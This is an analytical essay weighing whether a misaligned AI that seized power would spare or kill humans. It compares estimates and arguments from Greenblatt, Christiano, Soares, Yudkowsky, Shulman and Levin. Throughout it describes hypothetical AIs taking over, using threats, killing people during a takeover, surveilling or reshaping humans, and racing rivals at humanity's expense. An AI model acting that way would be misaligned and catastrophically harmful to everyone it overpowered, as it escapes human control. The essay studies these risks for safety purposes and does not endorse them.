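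The theory of comparative advantage can't show whether trade would protect humans, because it compares trading with not trading and leaves out theft. Yudkowsky gives an example of two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, their hours fall to 25 and 45.

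But Freedonia spends eight of its 25 hours making the buns it trades away. If it took the 15 hot dogs by force, it would need to work only 17 hours to produce the rest of what it consumes. Robbery would therefore be better for Freedonia than trade if it took less than eight hours of work, counting any losses from retaliation. Seizing Sylvania's land could benefit Freedonia even more, because it could use the land every year.

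Yudkowsky points to what happened when Europeans reached the Americas. Trade with Native Americans was often profitable, but the settlers could gain more from the land than from the labour of the people living on it. The United States later signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them. Many of the treaties recognised the nations' rights to land, but the nations had no court or army strong enough to enforce those rights.

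In the decision rule, selling something useful to an optimiser raises *p*, and laws against theft raise *c*, because a thief risks punishment. People now run the courts, police forces and armies that impose that punishment. If an indifferent optimiser could defeat or control these institutions, legal title to land would add nothing to *c*.

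## Reasons to spare or kill humans that do not depend on efficiency

If an optimiser could defeat every court and army, its own motives would determine whether people lived. Sparing them would probably take less than a billionth of what a patient optimiser could eventually have, so a motive worth slightly more than that could decide whether it spared or killed them. In the example of the AI that calculates digits of pi, taking humans' energy gains it 7,000 digits. If it valued human survival as much as 8,000 digits, it would leave them alone. When humans are harder to dislodge, taking their energy leaves it with 500 fewer digits, but it would still remove them if it were willing to give up 600 digits to be rid of them.

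Christiano notes in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He says people would spend far more than that on many kinds of goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

### What caring slightly means

A month's delay would put about 15 billion stars out of reach, according to Ord's figures for the reachable universe. Two AIs that could both be said to care slightly about living humans might differ on whether to wait that long for them. An AI that valued them as much as a thousand stars would not wait, but one willing to give up a billionth of everything within its reach, or a trillion stars, would.

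In the discussion of Ryan Greenblatt's notes on deaths in an AI takeover, which Redwood Research published in 2025, a reader raised this problem. The reader wrote that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he means an AI that would give up a small share of its resources to spare humans, however many resources it turned out to have. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly strict utilitarians, who judge actions by their total benefit, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

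Greenblatt accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans, who happened to be using the matter first. Another reader thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share humans' insensitivity to large numbers. The small share of resources needed to spare people therefore protects them only if the AI's concern for them grows with its resources, or if it has something like a rule against killing that applies regardless of the resources to be gained.

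### Whether training would leave some concern for humans

Christiano thinks an AI would probably care a little about humans. He expects its preferences to form messily, and he sees many ways it could come to care about the civilisation that created it. In another exchange with Soares, he pointed out that humans, the only example we have of a mind this capable, would give more than a millionth of their resources to help weaker creatures get what they want. Developers also train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the AIs for treating users well. Slight concern for humans uses few resources, so training would hardly select against it. Christiano finds it plausible that the chance of an AI caring a little is as low as 50%, but not 10%.

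An AI with many messy preferences might be more likely to care about humans. For illustration, if each preference independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of including some concern for humans, an AI with ten preferences would have about a 1% chance of caring, and one with 3,000 would have about a 95% chance. But preferences that came from the same training would not be independent. If something about that training ruled out concern for humans, having more preferences would make no difference.

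Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that human kindness depends on many details of how people evolved, because it was a by-product of selection for reproduction. Those details would be different for a very different mind, which would probably end up with something we wouldn't recognise as niceness. Soares expects even slight concern for humans to be very hard to instil.

He isn't reassured by chatbots that seem to care about people. A model can learn to predict what a caring person would write without caring itself. Even if it did care, he would expect it to value things that usually accompany human welfare, and a superintelligence might find ways to get those things without the welfare.

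We can't infer from one kind species how common kindness is among possible minds, so the evidence from humans is weaker than Christiano suggests. But Soares's point about details mostly counts against an AI being kind in exactly the way humans are. Christiano's argument requires only that an AI have some form of concern that leaves people alive, which should be easier to get.

### Keeping an altered version of humanity

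Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would fare well even if an AI cared about them slightly. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares such an AI to people who want to preserve nature but would happily remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise alter them to suit its other preferences.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s. Or it might decide that nearly all animals count as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these outcomes as illustrations, not predictions, and mostly expect that an AI wouldn't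 pick up such a preference at all.

Christiano answered that people who try to help another creature and find that it hates their help usually try something else, and that an AI with even a crude respect for what people wanted would notice that they didn't want to die. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them, though he wasn't sure what he would eventually conclude.

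How bad that would be depends on how far the AI went. Greenblatt counts a change as death if it is done without informed consent and the person would consider it as bad as dying, or if it turns them into someone extremely different. By that standard, an AI that rewired everyone to approve of it would count as having killed everyone.

### Payment from other agents

An AI that didn't care about humans might keep them alive because someone else would give it something in return. For example, it might expect to meet aliens one day who would trade resources for living humans.

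*Acausal trade* is the idea that agents who can never meet or communicate might still cooperate if each can work out what the other would do. An AI might spare humans because it reasons that distant agents who care about them would, in return, do something the AI values in their own part of the universe.

In a related example from Christiano, people who had kept control of their own future could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and offer resources to those that behaved kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind.

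Greenblatt puts more weight on trade than on kindness. In the discussion of his notes, he gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive, for its own sake, to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on it. He gave a 75% chance that trade would make this worthwhile for them, provided they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

A reader objected that the buyers could want almost anything. Aliens who were merely curious about humans might prefer a frozen specimen to a living society. An AI that didn't yet know who its customers would be could scan everyone's brain, store the scans and rebuild people later if anyone asked. The reader didn't think trade was more than 50% likely to save people from something like death, and would have said less than 1% if not for doubts about the reasoning.

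Soares also finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he says this isn't what most people have in mind when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave us alone. Researchers can study whether training makes an AI care about people, but nobody can currently test what distant aliens would pay for, so Greenblatt's 75% is much more precise than the evidence justifies.

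### Humans as a threat

Soares shares Yudkowsky's worry that people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival to it. He thinks the superintelligence would probably find it easier to take people apart than to monitor them well enough to catch clever humans trying to evade detection.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, replied under Soares's post that guarding humans would take few resources, because running several superintelligent AI police officers for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. He added that the same AIs could look after people's homes and control the technology around them.

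For an AI with a Dyson swarm, the arithmetic supports Shulman. A trillionth of the Sun's output would supply about 48 kilowatts for each person alive, nearly 500 times what a human body uses. But an AI that had only today's data centres would not have enough power to guard everyone. Even at 100 watts per person, guarding would take 800 gigawatts, about 15 times what all data centres draw. Guarding people would therefore be hardest early on, when they could do the AI the most harm.

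Another reader suggested that an AI could destroy people's technology and leave them alive, because eight billion people without factories couldn't build a rival any time soon. But most people depend on global supply chains for food, so this might still kill billions.

### Killing during a takeover

An AI might also kill people to gain control. Christiano thinks weaker AIs might threaten humans to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. Greenblatt likewise expects more deaths if the AIs are less powerful, because they would have fewer ways to be sure of winning. Failed attempts to take control could also kill many people. If there were many rogue AIs in different situations, it would be more likely that at least one would gain from something like a pandemic.

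Greenblatt is somewhat reassured that human coups usually kill only a small share of the population. Several readers found the comparison to AI weak, because a coup leader normally wants people to rule over and may fear sanctions after a massacre, while an AI with its own robots would need neither subjects nor trading partners. Greenblatt answered that some governments get their income from minerals and need few citizens, and that avoiding bloodshed is still often the best way to seize power.

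He also thinks an AI could often do better by gaining control gradually. Killing large numbers of people early would provoke a stronger response and make the outcome less predictable. Once the AI had nearly complete control, killing people would add little to its chances. This argument is convincing for an AI with plenty of time, but less so for one that expects its developers to discover its plans soon.

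### Races between AIs

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, because an AI that slowed down could lose much of its share of resources to faster rivals.

In the earlier example, an AI paused for a month to protect people, and its rivals' industry ended up about 10% larger than its own. Suppose there are only two AIs, equally matched until the pause, and each ends up with resources in proportion to its industry. If only one pauses, its share falls from 50% to about 47.5%, so it loses 5% of what it would have had. If both pause, each loses only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of what it would have had. An AI therefore loses over three billion times as much by pausing alone as by pausing together with its rival.

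In this example, both AIs could care enough about humans to accept the joint pause and still let everyone die, because neither would accept a 5% loss. A reliable agreement between them would solve the problem, and an AI able to negotiate over galaxies might well be able to negotiate a month's delay. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AIs to cooperate with one another, and he uses this to argue that they would leave humans out of their bargains. Such cooperation would also make this danger smaller.

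Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, races matter less, but there is also less reason to hope that rival AIs would protect people from one another.

### Impatience and harmful preferences

An impatient AI might refuse to wait even if it had no rivals. Greenblatt thinks this becomes a problem if a month's delay would lose an AI much more than a millionth of what it values. An AI that valued each year 0.0012% less than the year before would lose a millionth. Almost all human investors are far more impatient than that. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would be more willing to make deals with humans, because they would value an offer of resources now more than a share of distant galaxies.

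Other preferences could endanger people no matter how patient the AI was. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, and one that doesn't like humans very much. Training could produce preferences about humans because so much of the training material is about them. A reader of Greenblatt's notes suggested that if an AI merely enjoyed something humanlike, it might replace people with an imitation that needs fewer resources, as a soft toy can stand in for a pet.

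Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to want to kill most humans. He expects that an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people alive at the time. But the same reflection could weaken an AI's wish to protect those people, since that too is a preference about particular people.

### How Greenblatt combines these possibilities

Greenblatt's 2025 estimates are for a scenario in which misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power from humans. In that scenario, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die on average, and puts the chance of extinction at around 25%. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years.

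He starts with the chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from kindness or payment, and puts it at about 85%. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AIs might be impatient or caught in a race, or they might just never get round to it, since organisations rarely attend to their very smallest priorities. That leaves

0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.70

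He also gives a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on people. This reduces the chance that their motives aren't enough from 20% to about 15%, so the chance that people are protected from industrial expansion is about 72%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which lowers the risk slightly more. He estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

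| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or do something as bad to them | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No estimate, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. If they were independent, the total would be slightly lower, at 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the total share of people who die is

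0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Industrial expansion accounts for 15 of the 25 percentage points of extinction risk, so even on this fairly hopeful estimate, it is a more likely cause of human extinction than AIs aiming to kill people.

Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35% in the discussion, and put the chance of something close to extinction at about 25%. If the 25% also covers only industrial expansion, combining it with his other estimates gives a total extinction risk of about 32%.

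Greenblatt's separate figures of 35% for kindness and 75% for payment are also hard to reconcile with his 85%. If the two were independent, the chance of having at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84%. But he agrees that they are linked, because if humans turned out not to care about rescuing other humans, he would expect less from both AIs and aliens. That link should bring the chance below 84%. It should be lower still because his 75% for payment applies only if AIs care about acausal trade and nobody outbids the people's protectors.

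### Estimates from other people

A commenter at Redwood Research shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. The commenter gave about 1% to preferences left over from training, 1% to acausal trade with humans elsewhere, and 5 to 10% to aliens. The commenter reasoned that the AI probably wouldn't have taken over if training had given it the right kind of concern.

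Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12% lowers the chance that AIs have a motive to spare humans, and that this motive is enough, from about 70% to about 10%. In the other 90% or so of takeovers, little would stop industrial expansion from killing people. People who hold these two estimates could therefore agree about every physical fact and still reach opposite conclusions about whether most people would live.

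Levin argued in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), a page of short posts, that Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes in which some people die and others survive. He doesn't expect humans to die passively while AIs boil the oceans. He thinks they would fight, and either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He adds that hospitals, power grids and armies protect people well until they are overwhelmed, after which deaths rise sharply.

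Levin compares this to air accidents. Most kill nobody, and of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board. A crash has to fall within a narrow range of severity to kill only half the passengers. But some disasters kill an intermediate share of a population. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of the people in Europe, and no government stopped it.

Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would carefully weigh human lives against galaxies. When today's AIs defy people, he says, they have usually lapsed into a deluded or malicious persona. Such an AI might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed itself, so it wouldn't spare people just because that takes few resources.

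He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence wipes out humanity or leaves only a few people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures don't assume a takeover. If one happens, he expects about 89% of people to die. He doesn't show the calculation, but counting the first two groups as takeovers, with half of people dying on average in the 8%, gives the same result:

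(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89

If that is how Levin got his figure, it leaves out any takeover in which the AIs spare nearly everyone. Greenblatt includes those cases, so the gap between 50% and 89% partly reflects what each counts as a takeover.

All of these numbers are personal judgements. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and no experiment or historical record shows how often a superintelligence spares the people it has overpowered. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes a remark about AI doom estimates that also applies here: "They're just giving you their gut feeling." The calculations still help identify which guesses matter most. Changing Greenblatt's 4% for hostile motives to 8% would barely affect his total, while changing his 85% could more than triple the chance of mass death from industrial expansion.

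Greenblatt, Levin and Christiano agree that the exact chance of billions of deaths should make little difference to how seriously people take the risk. Christiano says it would be unacceptable at 10%, 50% or 90%. Shulman thinks the figure still matters because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He says telling them that they will almost certainly die could mislead them if the real chance were much lower, and compares this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone.
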